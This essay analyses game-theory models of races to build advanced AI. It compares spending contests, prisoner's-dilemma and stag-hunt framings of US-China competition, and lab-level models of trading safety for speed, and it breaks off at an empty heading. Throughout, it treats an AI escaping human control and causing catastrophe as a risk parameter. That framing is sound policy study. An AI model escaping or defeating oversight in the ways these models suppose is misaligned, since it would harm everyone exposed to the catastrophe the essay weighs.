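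A limit on spending can bring back a pure equilibrium. Suppose that the two equal developers cannot spend more than 4, because chips are scarce or they have agreed to a cap. If both spend 4, each expects half the prize minus its spending, which is 5 − 4 = 1. Neither can spend more, and a developer that spends less loses the race, so the best it can get by deviating is 0, by staying out. Both spending 4 is therefore an equilibrium, and each developer expects a gain of 1 instead of none. The same argument works for any limit below 5. Whether the race has a pure equilibrium may therefore depend on a budget limit, which the simplest version of the model leaves out.

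### The race up a leaderboard

Winning everything by a hair is an extreme assumption. On LM Arena, a leaderboard that ranks AI models by people's choices between pairs of answers, a slightly better model wins only slightly more than half of its comparisons. The model that Raman and colleagues propose reflects this. Developers invest in capabilities such as coding or mathematics, and each wants to win as many comparisons as it can, net of its costs. In the simplest version there are two developers and one capability, which equals the amount invested. A developer that invests *x* against a rival's *y* gets

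1/(1 + e^(−*s*(*x* − *y*))) − *cx*.

The fraction is its probability of winning a comparison, which is 1/2 at a tie and approaches 1 as the lead grows. The steepness *s* measures how sharply users distinguish a better model from a worse one, and *c* is the cost of a unit of investment. This payoff has no jumps, yet Raman and colleagues prove that no pure equilibrium exists if *s* is greater than 4*c*.

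Their argument begins with ties, where a little extra investment raises a developer's probability of winning at a rate of *s*/4 per unit and costs *c* per unit. If *s* exceeds 4*c*, each developer therefore gains by investing more than its rival. When one developer is behind, each further unit of investment adds more to its chances the closer it gets to the leader, so it does best either by investing nothing or by trying to overtake. The only pair of investments left to check is one in which the leader invests something and its rival invests nothing.

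With a steepness of 5 and a cost of 1, the leader's best investment against a rival that invests zero is about 0.19, which wins it 72 per cent of comparisons. The rival wins the other 28 per cent at no cost, so its payoff is 0.28. If the rival instead invests about 0.38, it gains the same lead over the leader and wins 72 per cent of comparisons, for a payoff of 0.34. The rival does better by overtaking the leader, so this pair is not an equilibrium either.

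If the developers kept taking turns to choose their best response, the first would next overtake its rival by raising its investment to 0.58. Overtaking that would cost the rival more than it would gain, so the rival would return to zero. The first would then cut its investment to 0.19, and the cycle would begin again.

A mixed equilibrium nevertheless exists by Glicksberg's theorem, which requires only a compact range of investments and a continuous payoff. The payoff is continuous, and investments can be restricted to the compact range from 0 to 1 because investing more than 1 costs more than a player could win. *The Power of Passivity in the Hirshleifer Contest Under Small Noise* (2025) applies the theorem this way to the same contest with any number of players. The contest is named after the economist Jack Hirshleifer, who proposed its formula in the 1980s as a model of military conflict.

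We can also calculate the equilibrium for a steepness of 5 and a cost of 1. Each developer invests nothing with probability 0.40 and invests 0.355 with probability 0.60. A developer that invests 0.355 more than its rival wins 85.5 per cent of comparisons. Investing nothing earns 0.40 × 0.5 + 0.60 × 0.145, and investing 0.355 earns 0.40 × 0.855 + 0.60 × 0.5 − 0.355. Both come to about 0.29, and no other investment earns more. If neither developer invested anything, each would earn 0.5.

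*Equilibrium in the symmetric Hirshleifer contest* (Ewerhart and Sun, 2018) proves that this equilibrium is the only one when the two players are equal, and that each player chooses among a finite number of investments, including zero. *A Typology of Military Conflict Based on the Hirshleifer Contest* (Ewerhart, 2021) extends the result to two unequal players. When *s* is at most 4*c* and the players are equal, both invest nothing, because no investment raises the probability of winning by enough to be worth making. As the steepness grows, payoffs approach those of the all-pay auction, where any lead is decisive.

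Diminishing returns can restore a pure equilibrium even when users are very discerning. Raman and colleagues prove that one exists if the returns to investment diminish fast enough relative to the steepness, because the payoff is then concave. Suppose, for example, that capability is *a* times the natural logarithm of 1 + *x*. Their condition then holds if *a* times the steepness is at most 1. With a steepness of 5 and *a* at 0.2, the probability of winning simplifies to

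(1 + *x*)/((1 + *x*) + (1 + *y*)).

If a unit of investment costs 0.05, both developers invest 4 in equilibrium, and each gets 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. A developer that moved to 8 while the other stayed at 4 would get only 0.24, and one that dropped to zero would get 0.17. With constant returns and the same cost and steepness, there would be no pure equilibrium. A forecast that AI developers will settle into steady levels of spending therefore depends on how fast returns diminish, and Raman and colleagues do not directly test their assumptions about this. They also assume that developers care about their win rate and not their rank, and acknowledge that this assumption affects whether an equilibrium exists. If there were a separate prize for first place, payoffs would again jump at a tie.

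### What existence leaves open

Raman and colleagues concentrate on pure equilibria partly because these do not require developers to randomise. A company is unlikely to decide by lottery whether to build a data centre. A common defence of mixed equilibria is that each company chooses for definite reasons that its rivals cannot see, so its choice only looks random to them. This defence fits secret research better than data centres, which rivals can watch being built and respond to.

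Even on this reading, a mixed equilibrium rules out little. In the all-pay auction, any bid from 0 to 10 is consistent with it, so a single race could hardly prove it wrong. Trends over time may not show whether developers are in equilibrium either. Raman and colleagues found that the gap between the leading and tenth-ranked models on LM Arena shrank by 53 per cent between July 2024 and September 2026. Developers settling at similar levels of investment could have produced that trend, but so could developers that kept overtaking each other without reaching an equilibrium.

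Existence proofs based on Kakutani's theorem also do not locate the equilibrium, since the theorem guarantees only that a fixed point exists. Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026) note in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* that no efficient method can find an equilibrium in every game unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false. Nash's theorem applies to both the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt, so a developer that knows only that its race has an equilibrium still does not know whether to race or pace.

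## Whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt

Public debate about AGI is often about which of these two games the United States and China are playing. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that a state a few months behind on AGI might stay behind for good, so either side would be too tempted to break any arms-control agreement. Hunter Ash argued in 2026 that deterrence cannot work as it does for nuclear weapons. A state can build a bomb without using it, but if AGI is dangerous, building it and "firing" it are the same act. A state that holds back therefore has nothing to retaliate with, and Ash concludes that a state should race unless the chance of catastrophe is "well north of 50%". *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, an August 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, quotes both writers and argues that they have misidentified the game.

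### The case for the prisoner's dilemma

In the one-shot model of Abraham and colleagues, two countries each choose a baseline pace or an accelerated one that neglects safety, and exactly one of them develops AGI. The country that does receives *A* and the other receives *B*. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of developing AGI. If only one accelerates, the slower country develops it with probability *x*, which is less than a half. If either accelerates, each country's payoff falls by *c*, which covers harm from misuse, loss of control and conflict between great powers.

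When both are at the baseline, a country that accelerates raises its chance of being first from 1/2 to 1 − *x*, and both countries incur the cost. It gains by doing so if

(0.5 − *x*)(A − B) > *c*.

If A is 10, B is 2 and *x* is 1/4, the left side is 2. The game is then a prisoner's dilemma if *c* is 1, because accelerating is worthwhile, and a stag hunt if *c* is 3, because it is not. Joint acceleration is an equilibrium in both cases. Once its rival has accelerated, a country loses *c* whatever it does, so it is better off accelerating too and having an even chance of winning.

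Abraham and colleagues then let the countries choose again in every round until AGI arrives. Both can now use a *grim trigger*, which means keeping to the baseline until someone accelerates and then accelerating for good. The countries also earn returns from ordinary AI progress while they wait, and cooperation is easier to sustain if the baseline pace earns more and AGI is unlikely to come soon. But their formula implies that cooperation can survive even without those returns. A country that breaks the agreement has better odds only until its rival responds, yet both will bear the cost whenever AGI arrives. If *h* is the chance that AGI arrives in any one round, breaking the agreement pays only if

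*h*(0.5 − *x*)(A − B) > *c*.

The agreement now holds as long as *h* is below one half, using the same numbers that gave a prisoner's dilemma in the one-shot game. A round is the time it takes a country to notice that its rival has accelerated and to respond. Aschenbrenner worries about breakout, in which AI that speeds up its own development could finish the race before the other side reacts. That would make *h* large, and repeating the game would then do little to sustain the agreement.

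Root is more pessimistic about repetition. In the first of Root's models, cooperation between the United States and China would bring the most economic growth, but sabotaging each other is the dominant equilibrium. Root then adds repeated play, the option of striking first, and "wonder weapons" that AGI might make possible, and finds that each makes the rivalry worse. Conditions in which the two countries might cooperate to stop AGI from spreading appear only when the model includes risks that build up over time, such as misuse, misalignment and proliferation. The two RAND papers therefore reach different conclusions about repetition, but both find that a large enough shared danger can end the dilemma.

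A third version leaves that danger out of the payoffs. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) defines each country's payoff as its own capability minus ψ times its rival's. Safety work slows the growth of capability, so each country does as little as it can. Catalini and colleagues call this a prisoner's dilemma, which it is only if ψ is greater than 1. Suppose racing brings a country a capability of 10 and pacing brings 6. If ψ is 1/2, each gets 5 when both race and 3 when both pace, so both are better off when both race. If ψ is 3/2, each gets −5 when both race and −3 when both pace, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Racing is dominant in both cases because no catastrophe can reduce anyone's payoff. Catalini and colleagues defend leaving catastrophe out by saying that defeat by a rival is an immediate risk, while misalignment is a prospective one. Some governments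 may well think that way, but then the conclusion comes almost entirely from an assumption about what they care about.

### The case for the stag hunt

The LessWrong post adds the danger of losing control of the AI back into the game. Its two sides each choose whether to try to build superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly everything. If neither tries, nothing changes and both get 0. If both try, each is equally likely to win. A winner that keeps control of its AI gets W, and its rival loses L. With probability *p* the winner loses control, and both sides lose D.

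A side that races while its rival pauses expects (1 − *p*)W − *p*D. Pausing is the better reply if that is less than zero, which means

*p* > W/(W + D).

If catastrophe is nine times as bad as victory is good, the threshold is 10 per cent. If it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1 per cent. Ash's figure of 50 per cent is correct only if catastrophe is exactly as bad as victory is good. The table shows one side's payoffs above and below the 10 per cent threshold, with W and L at 1 and D at 9.

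| | *p* = 5% | *p* = 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0 | 0 |
| This side races alone | 0.5 | −1 |
| Both race | −0.45 | −1.8 |
| This side pauses alone | −1.4 | −2.6 |

At 5 per cent, each side does better by racing whatever its rival does, though both would prefer a joint pause. At 20 per cent, each side does best by copying the other.

The cost of losing the race, L, does not appear in the threshold because a side whose rival has paused cannot lose to it. Against a rival that races, L does matter. Pausing then gives −(1 − *p*)L − *p*D, and racing gives (1 − *p*)(W − L)/2 − *p*D. The danger is the same in both, so it cancels, and racing is better by

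(1 − *p*)(W + L)/2.

So racing is always the best reply to racing in this model, and the worse it is to lose, the more a side suffers by pausing alone. In the 20 per cent column, a side should pause if it thinks the probability that its rival will pause is above 44 per cent. If L is 5 instead of 1, that threshold rises to 71 per cent. Fear of defeat cannot turn this stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma, but it can keep both sides racing unless each is confident enough that the other will pause.

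Ash is right that nobody could retaliate against a finished AGI, but in the post's model the risk from a state's own system deters it, so retaliation is unnecessary. Katja Grace, an AI researcher, had made a similar argument in TIME in 2023. She argued that one party can win a classic arms race by getting ahead, but the winner of this race may be the AI, in which case rushing is a losing move.

The values of W and D are open to dispute. One reader of the post objected that the gain from victory could be larger than the loss from catastrophe, if one counts everything a winner might do with the resources of the universe. The reader added that, for an individual decision-maker, fast progress could mean the difference between dying of old age and living more or less for ever. If W is twice D, the threshold rises to 67 per cent. Assigning zero to a joint pause is also a choice. If a pause is worth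 V, the threshold becomes (W − V)/(W + D). With D at nine times W, a pause that leads to safe AGI later and is worth half of W lowers the threshold to 5 per cent. A pause with a value of −W, perhaps because cures arrive too late, raises it to 20 per cent.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes that voluntary pauses are unlikely to work. It describes a "suicide region" in which states race although they expect to lose by it, because leading is still better than following. But the 20 per cent column above has the same feature, since each side expects −1.8 from the joint race and still prefers that to pausing alone. In a one-shot game, a race that both sides expect to regret may therefore have a joint pause as a second equilibrium. A voluntary agreement could then be enough to move them to it, provided that each can check on the other.

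Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, call mutual restraint the rational choice for each state. In a stag hunt, that is true only if each state expects the other to show restraint. Wagman (2026) makes this point in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, and thinks that shared warning signs and enforceable brakes could make each side confident enough that the other is constrained, even without trust. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in their sequel, *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, that outsiders can verify and audit limits on how companies develop and deploy frontier AI. If so, the stag hunt is a much more hopeful game than the prisoner's dilemma, because verification could give each state the confidence it needs to show restraint. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, each state would still gain by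 cheating even if it knew the other was complying, unless cheating also carried a penalty.

### When one state is ahead

Both of these models treat the two sides as equals. Roussel and colleagues let one state lead, and use four variables:

- the gap in capability between the two states;
- the winner's advantage, which runs from 0, if losing safely is as good as winning, to 1, if the winner takes everything;
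- the cost of losing control of superintelligence, on a scale where a safe win is worth 1;
- technological uncertainty, which makes the more capable state less sure to win.

A state that races and wins has a 15 per cent chance of losing control. Pausing removes that risk if the state wins, but makes it less likely to win. The table applies the formulas to a winner-takes-all race with low uncertainty and lists the costs of losing control at which each result holds.

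| Equilibrium | Equal states | Leader wins 88% of the time at equal pace |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | below 1.6 | below 1.4 |
| Either both race or both pause | 1.6 to 8.9 | never |
| Leader pauses, laggard races | never | 1.4 to 3.6 |
| Both pause | above 8.9 | above 3.6 |

Roussel and colleagues call these four worlds Preemption, Trust, Subversion and Safe Harmony. Trust is the stag hunt. Preemption includes the prisoner's dilemma, along with other games in which a joint race is the only equilibrium. Subversion has no counterpart in games between equals. In it, the leader is careful because it will probably win anyway, while the laggard takes risks because that is its only chance of catching up.

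Pausing can be the best reply to a racing rival in this model, unlike in the LessWrong post's model, because a state that pauses may still win, and if it does, nobody loses control. Among equals, pausing against a racing rival lowers the chance of catastrophe only from 15 per cent to about 12 per cent, so the harm from a catastrophe has to reach 8.9 before the lower risk outweighs the worse odds of winning.

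Pausing is easier when the race is less decisive. Doubling the uncertainty lowers the two thresholds for equal states from 1.6 and 8.9 to 0.8 and 2.2, because cutting corners then gives a smaller advantage. Reducing the winner's advantage to 0.7 instead lowers the thresholds to 0.8 and 5.9.

Roussel and colleagues describe the fourth variable as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible. But in their equations one state always wins, so the variable measures luck. For the same reason, a joint pause in their model is a slower race that one state wins safely. An indefinite moratorium would have a different payoff, so the thresholds above would not apply to it.

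### What would settle the dispute

Joint racing is an equilibrium of both games, so observing that governments and companies race today does not show which game they are in. Evidence about the assumptions on which the two camps differ would be more telling.

One of these is how much each side cares about its lead. Suppose that each subtracts ψ times its rival's payoff from its own, as in Catalini and colleagues' model, but with catastrophe included. A disaster that ruins both sides then partly cancels out. If L equals W, pausing is the best reply to a pause only if

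*p* > W(1 + ψ)/(W(1 + ψ) + D(1 − ψ)).

With D at nine times W, the threshold is 10 per cent when ψ is 0, 25 per cent when it is 1/2 and 50 per cent when it is 0.8. When ψ is 1, a side cares only about the difference between the two payoffs, and no risk short of certainty would make it pause. American export controls on chips fit a high ψ, since they cost American firms sales in order to hold China back, but they also fit a state that cares only about its own safety and fears what China would do with AGI. A better test would be whether either government accepts an agreement that helps both countries but helps the other more. Boris Babic and Brian Wong, writing in Fortune (2026), think both countries could gain from trade and from avoiding an escalation that starts with one side overestimating the threat from the other. They conclude that the competition looks more like a stag hunt than a race.

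The camps also differ about *p* and about what winning is worth. Roussel and colleagues base their 15 per cent on surveys. In one survey of over 2,700 researchers, between 38 and 51 per cent gave at least a 10 per cent chance to disasters as bad as human extinction. Such surveys measure the opinions of experts who have never seen a superintelligence. Tests of whether developers can detect and correct misbehaviour in their strongest current systems give more direct evidence, though those systems may be much weaker than a superintelligence.

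The prize is easier to study, because researchers can already measure how long rivals take to match a leading model and how quickly armies and firms put it to use. *Against racing to AGI* points out that the case for racing depends on a decisive strategic advantage, without which losing would be far less frightening. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, argues that a state that built AGI would not automatically become dominant, because it would still have to convert AGI into wealth and power, which could sometimes prove unworkable. If AI leads are short, or slow to affect armies and economies, then W is smaller than Aschenbrenner supposes, and the threshold is lower too.

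Lowering *p* can stop a joint pause from being an equilibrium. University of Technology Sydney's *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026) argues that the two countries can make the race safer even though they cannot slow it. Suppose they cut the risk from 12 to 8 per cent, with W and L at 1 and D at 9. Each side's expected loss from a joint race falls from 1.08 to 0.72. But the risk is now below the 10 per cent threshold, so a joint pause is no longer an equilibrium, even though both sides would still prefer it. This is a good reason to agree on a pause first if one is possible, but it doesn't justify refusing safety work if a pause is impossible.

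Perhaps the least discussed assumption is that only the winner's AI can cause a catastrophe. The LessWrong post supposes that the first superintelligence could defeat or prevent any later one. If it could not, a second racer would add to the danger. Let *k* be the chance that the loser also finishes its system, and suppose that this system is as likely as the winner's to escape control. With L equal to W, pausing is then the best reply even to a rival that races if

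*p* > W/(*k*D).

If *k* is 1 and D is nine times W, that threshold is 11 per cent. The game is then a prisoner's dilemma below 10 per cent and a stag hunt only between 10 and 11 per cent, and above 11 per cent a joint pause is the only equilibrium. If *k* is one half, the stag hunt extends to 22 per cent. The possibility that a joint pause is the only equilibrium comes up only in the author's reply to a reader's comment on the post, but it deserves more attention because it would remove the need for trust. Abraham and colleagues' model also leaves it out, because one country's acceleration does all the damage. They acknowledge that the game would change if a second country's acceleration added to the damage.

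But *Information Hazards in AI Races* finds that if countries race anyway, the race is more dangerous the more the eventual loser affects safety. The reason is *moral hazard*, which means that developers take more risks when others bear part of the harm. Evidence on *k* would include how often a developer that falls behind goes on to build an equally capable system, and whether the leader could stop it without going to war.

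Finally, in most of these models, both sides have the same beliefs. Suppose instead that both sides put D at nine times W and only the winner's AI is dangerous, but the United States puts *p* at 20 per cent and China at 5 per cent. China races whatever the United States does. The United States would match a pause, but it expects China to race and so races too. A joint pause is an equilibrium only if the less worried side's estimate of *p* is above the threshold, so raising the more worried side's estimate further has no effect.

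The LessWrong post cites statements by people in charge as grounds for optimism. Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have put the chance of catastrophe at 10 per cent or more, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has called it "probably non-negligible", and Xi Jinping has mentioned the risk of losing control. A figure of 10 per cent is on the threshold if D is nine times W, and nobody has asked these people how they compare the two. Roussel and colleagues add that 28 countries signed a declaration on catastrophic AI risks in 2023 and that several governments then set up safety institutes. The Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (September 2026) reported that fears of catastrophe had put AI at the top of the agenda for the two leaders' next meeting. A government that hopes its rival will slow down can voice such fears without holding them, so actions that put it at a disadvantage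 would be better evidence of belief. For example, a state with a low estimate of *p* has no reason to admit inspectors to its data centres or hold back a system it could have finished.

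## How the number of competitors changes the equilibrium

A prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt between the United States and China has two players, but several companies are racing too, and others may join. An extra competitor makes the rest hurry more in some models of the race and less in others. It also adds another system that could fail and another party that has to agree to any pause.

### Teams that trade safety for speed

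The earliest of these models is in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Each of *n* teams has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A working AI is worth 1 to the team that built it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the *enmity* between teams. At an enmity of 0, a team values a rival's success as much as its own, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

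Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the position of AI researchers at the time, who knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be. If every team chooses the same *s*, each wins with probability 1/*n*. A team that trims its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and taking a win from a rival is worth *es*. The extra danger ε costs the team something only if it would have won anyway, which has probability 1/*n*. In equilibrium the gain equals the cost, so

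*s* = μ/(*en*),

or 1 if that is smaller. Below full safety, doubling the number of teams halves the safety level. Trimming safety still gains a team as much as before, but the team is less likely to win and so less likely to suffer from its own carelessness.

If each team knows only its own capability *x*, it chooses a safety level of *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), up to 1, so the weakest teams take the largest risks. If capabilities are public, the leader's safety level equals its lead over the second team divided by *e*. For example, a leader that is 0.2 ahead when enmity *e* is 0.5 chooses a safety level of 0.4. Its rival would have to choose 0.2 to draw level, which would give it a payoff of 0.2. Letting the leader win would give the rival the same payoff, half of 0.4. If the leader were any more careful, the rival would overtake it. Extra teams shrink the lead because one is more likely to be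 close behind.

The table shows the probability of disaster, calculated from the formulas with an enmity of 0.5. A higher μ means skill matters more relative to cutting corners.

| What teams know | 2 teams, μ = 2 | 5 teams, μ = 2 | 2 teams, μ = 5 | 5 teams, μ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| Their own capability | 19% | 44% | 3% | 1% |
| Everyone's capability | 23% | 45% | 10% | 22% |

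Adding teams usually increases the danger. The exception is a race in which skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own skill. In such a race, only weak teams take risks, and the best of five teams, for example, is unlikely to be weak.

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that the danger is always lowest when teams know nothing. It is less clear whether public knowledge is worse than private knowledge. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, extend the model to a race between two states in which luck helps decide the winner. States that learn each other's capability may cut safety drastically if they are nearly level, or compete less if they are far apart. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only when small leads are decisive.

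Armstrong and colleagues suggest merging teams or reducing the enmity between them. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) examines one way to reduce enmity, in which every firm promises to donate part of any enormous profits from AI. If firms pledge half and value the recipients' gains as much as their own, their effective enmity halves. For five teams with public capabilities and a μ of 2, that cuts the risk from 45 to 27 per cent, nearly as much as merging them into two teams would.

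### Dividing the same resources among more firms

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, every new team brings its own capability, so the industry grows as teams join. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, instead hold the industry's total resources fixed and vary the number of firms that share them. Each firm divides its share between speed, which raises its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe but delays arrival. As the number of firms rises, more of the total goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic when it does. According to UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, the model assumes that firms see enormous value in being first and that unsafe development could end in catastrophe.

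Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that firms expect to gain from achieving AGI only when the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level, firms race even though they expect a loss. Dziuda explains in UChicago News that staying out would not spare a firm the catastrophe, which is the same reason racing was the best reply to racing in the stag hunt between two states.

The critical number also determines whether limits on computing power help. More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but when there are few firms, the extra resources can also make AGI safer, because each firm can put more into both speed and safety. A cap on computing power could therefore make AGI less safe when there are few firms. In this model, a new competitor could also improve the outcome if it were a public project that put safety first, partly by encouraging private firms to be more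 careful.

### Three labs and a common speed limit

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, numerically models a race between three labs. The race covers a *takeoff period*, which begins when AI can automate the engineering of AI systems and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to devote to capability research and keeps that share fixed throughout. Safety research gets 5 per cent of the computing power, and the rest serves customers.

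The hazard rises with capability and with the pace of progress, and falls as safety knowledge accumulates. A slower lab therefore knows more about safety when it reaches each level of capability, though it also spends more months exposed to the danger there. A catastrophe at any lab ruins them all. Otherwise each lab ends up with a business worth B, and one of them also wins a prize worth Π. A lab that is a year ahead of a rival has 2.5 times that rival's chance of the prize. Each lab maximises

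(chance of no catastrophe) × (discount for waiting) × (B + Π × chance of winning).

Consider a delay of one more month. Let V be the amount by which it lowers the hazard, added up over the whole takeoff, if every lab waits. A rule that binds all *N* labs gets the full benefit V and costs the industry only *r*, the monthly discount rate, because somebody still wins the prize. A lab that waits alone lowers the total hazard by only V/*N*. It also loses *r*, plus some of its chance of winning. If κ measures how much a month's lead matters and π is the prize's share of everything at stake, the lab is willing to wait only if

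V > *Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π.

With Gan's numbers, labs under a common rule slow down until another month of delay would lower the hazard by only 0.25 per cent. Racing labs stop slowing down when another month would still lower it by 8.3 per cent. Of that figure, 0.25 points come from discounting, 0.5 from each lab counting only a third of the hazard it creates, and 7.5 from the contest for the prize. The table shows the resulting equilibria and the common rule. The 37 months come from Gan's formula for arrival dates.

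| | Computing power spent on research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Each lab counts all the hazard it creates, but the contest remains | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| No contest, but each lab counts only a third of its hazard | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Removing the contest before labs count all the hazard they create closes 91 per cent of the gap in risk between the race and the common rule. Removing it afterwards closes only the remaining 39 per cent. The average over the two orders is 65 per cent. The order matters because the effects of the contest and of uncounted hazard multiply each other. A lab that counts a third of its hazard behaves as though every gain from speed, including its better odds of winning the prize, were three times as large.

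Gan repeats the calculation with a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe at full speed. The contest's share of the danger is then 69 per cent if it is removed first and 20 per cent if it is removed second, an average of 44 per cent. Whether the contest causes most of the danger therefore depends on the order of removal and the estimate of the danger.

The common rule maximises the labs' joint payoff, which leaves out the harm a catastrophe would do to everyone else, so society might prefer to go even slower. But society might also be unwilling to wait as long as the rule requires. If the rule can delay the end of the takeoff by at most 12 months, the chance of catastrophe is still 47 per cent.

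### More labs, one careful lab and open research

In the main version of Gan's model, two labs put 11 per cent of their computing power into research and run a 53 per cent risk of catastrophe. Three labs put in 50 per cent and run a 75 per cent risk. Four or five labs put in 95 per cent, which is all they have left after safety research, and run an 81 per cent risk. An extra lab gives each of the others one more rival to take the prize from. It also reduces the share of the hazard that each lab causes, because Gan divides a fixed industry hazard by the number of labs.

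One lab acting carefully on its own reduces the risk much less than a common rule for all labs. If one of three labs cuts its research to 0.06 per cent, the level under the common rule, its rivals cut theirs only from 50 to 35 per cent. The risk falls from 75 to 57 per cent, which is 27 per cent of the reduction under the common rule.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more optimistic about leading by example. They find that if one firm convincingly commits to moving cautiously, its competitors should slow down too. In Gan's model, the response to a small slowdown depends on the number of labs, *N*. Rivals slow down if the value of the prize divided by the value of each lab's business, Π/B, is greater than *N*(*N* − 2), and speed up if it is smaller. With two labs, rivals always slow down. With four, they do so only if the prize is worth more than eight times as much as each lab's business.

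Gan also considers an ideal form of open source, in which every lab publishes all its capability findings as soon as it makes them. No lab can then get ahead, so the contest disappears. Each lab's research also advances every other lab's systems, so each lab bears the full hazard that its own research adds, and the labs slow to the same pace as under the common rule. Real releases come late and omit some findings. They also reach foreign rivals, which the model does not include. The model also leaves out misuse, because Gan treats the danger as misalignment.

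In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams that know they are exactly level take no safety precautions, because any team can still pull ahead by being less careful than the others. Publication that brings labs level but leaves them time to race ahead before the next release might therefore be worse than secrecy.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Gan, each company agrees to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check that the controls work, hire an independent auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee the results. The accord is voluntary, sets no penalties and does not limit the speed of development. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data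 centre expansion* (2026) reports that Trump also plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing.

In Gan's model, the accord does not slow the race, because each lab gains as much from speed as before. This follows almost directly from the set-up, in which labs choose their speed freely both with and without the accord. An auditor who could stop a training run would change the game, but the accord includes no penalties.

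The calculations are more informative about what better safety work could achieve. If the accord led every lab to raise the share of its computing power used for safety from 5 to 25 per cent, the labs would respond by racing harder, putting all of the other 75 per cent into research. The risk would still fall from 75 to 54 per cent, a slightly larger reduction than one lab achieves by almost stopping its research. Under a common rule with the same share for safety, the risk would be 4 per cent. However, the accord doesn't specify a share, and Gan does not model how well audits work.

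### What the numbers rest on

The inputs describe a scenario and are not measurements. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75 per cent risk from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then assumes that racing labs spend half of their computing power on research, and sets κ to make this an equilibrium. The 18 months for three labs is therefore an input to the model, while the 69 months under a common rule is a result. Setting κ this way also guarantees that the contest explains much of the racing, because it must account for whatever discounting and the shared hazard cannot.

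The 69-month figure also depends on the assumption that computing power doubles every six months, however little of it labs use for research. Because of this growth, cutting the research share by a factor of about 800 makes the takeoff only about four times as long. But a firm that had almost stopped developing new models might not keep buying chips at that rate.

No value of κ makes the assumed race an equilibrium if the takeoff at full speed is shorter than about 13 months, because each month then carries so much danger that finishing sooner greatly reduces exposure to it. In a nine-month takeoff, a lab whose rivals spend half of their computing power on research would do better by spending either almost nothing or the maximum. No value works either if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 11.8 per cent, because discounting and the shared hazard are then enough to make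 labs go faster than the assumed speed. Surveys of AI researchers, which Gan cites, report medians of 5 to 10 per cent. Those estimates do not assume a full-speed takeoff, so the model's figure should be higher, but not obviously above 11.8 per cent.

When the fit fails, the labs may still race. If Gan keeps κ at its original value and shortens the takeoff to nine or twelve months, the labs spend the maximum on research. A more basic uncertainty is how fast safety research reduces the danger. At half the assumed rate, Gan's search finds no equilibrium in which all three labs choose the same share. If safety research achieved nothing, delay would only prolong exposure to the danger, and the labs would not slow down whether they raced or followed a common rule.

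### Getting everyone to pause

A common rule needs everyone's consent unless somebody can impose it. As an illustration not taken from these papers, suppose that one racer is enough to endanger everybody, so a joint pause works only if every player prefers it to racing. A player prefers the pause if it thinks catastrophe is likely enough to outweigh the prize. If each of n players independently has a 90 per cent chance of holding that view, the chance that they all hold it is 0.9^n, which falls as n grows.

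| Players | Chance that all prefer a joint pause |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.81 |
| 5 | 0.59 |
| 10 | 0.35 |

To have a 90 per cent chance of unanimity among ten players, each would need a 99 per cent chance of preferring the pause.

A joint pause is harder to reach with more players when each is unsure what the others prefer. Suppose each player thinks any given rival has a 90 per cent chance of preferring a joint pause, independently of the others. Suppose also that a player who prefers a pause will join only if the chance that all its rivals prefer one is at least 50 per cent. With five players that chance is 0.9⁴, or 66 per cent, so the player joins. With ten players it is 0.9⁹, or 39 per cent, so the player races. Ten players might therefore all race even if they would all prefer to pause.

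Assuming independence is probably too pessimistic. Developers read the same research and see the same accidents, so their views tend to move together. If they all changed their minds at the same time, the chance of unanimity would be 90 per cent no matter how many developers there were.

### Why the models disagree about adding players

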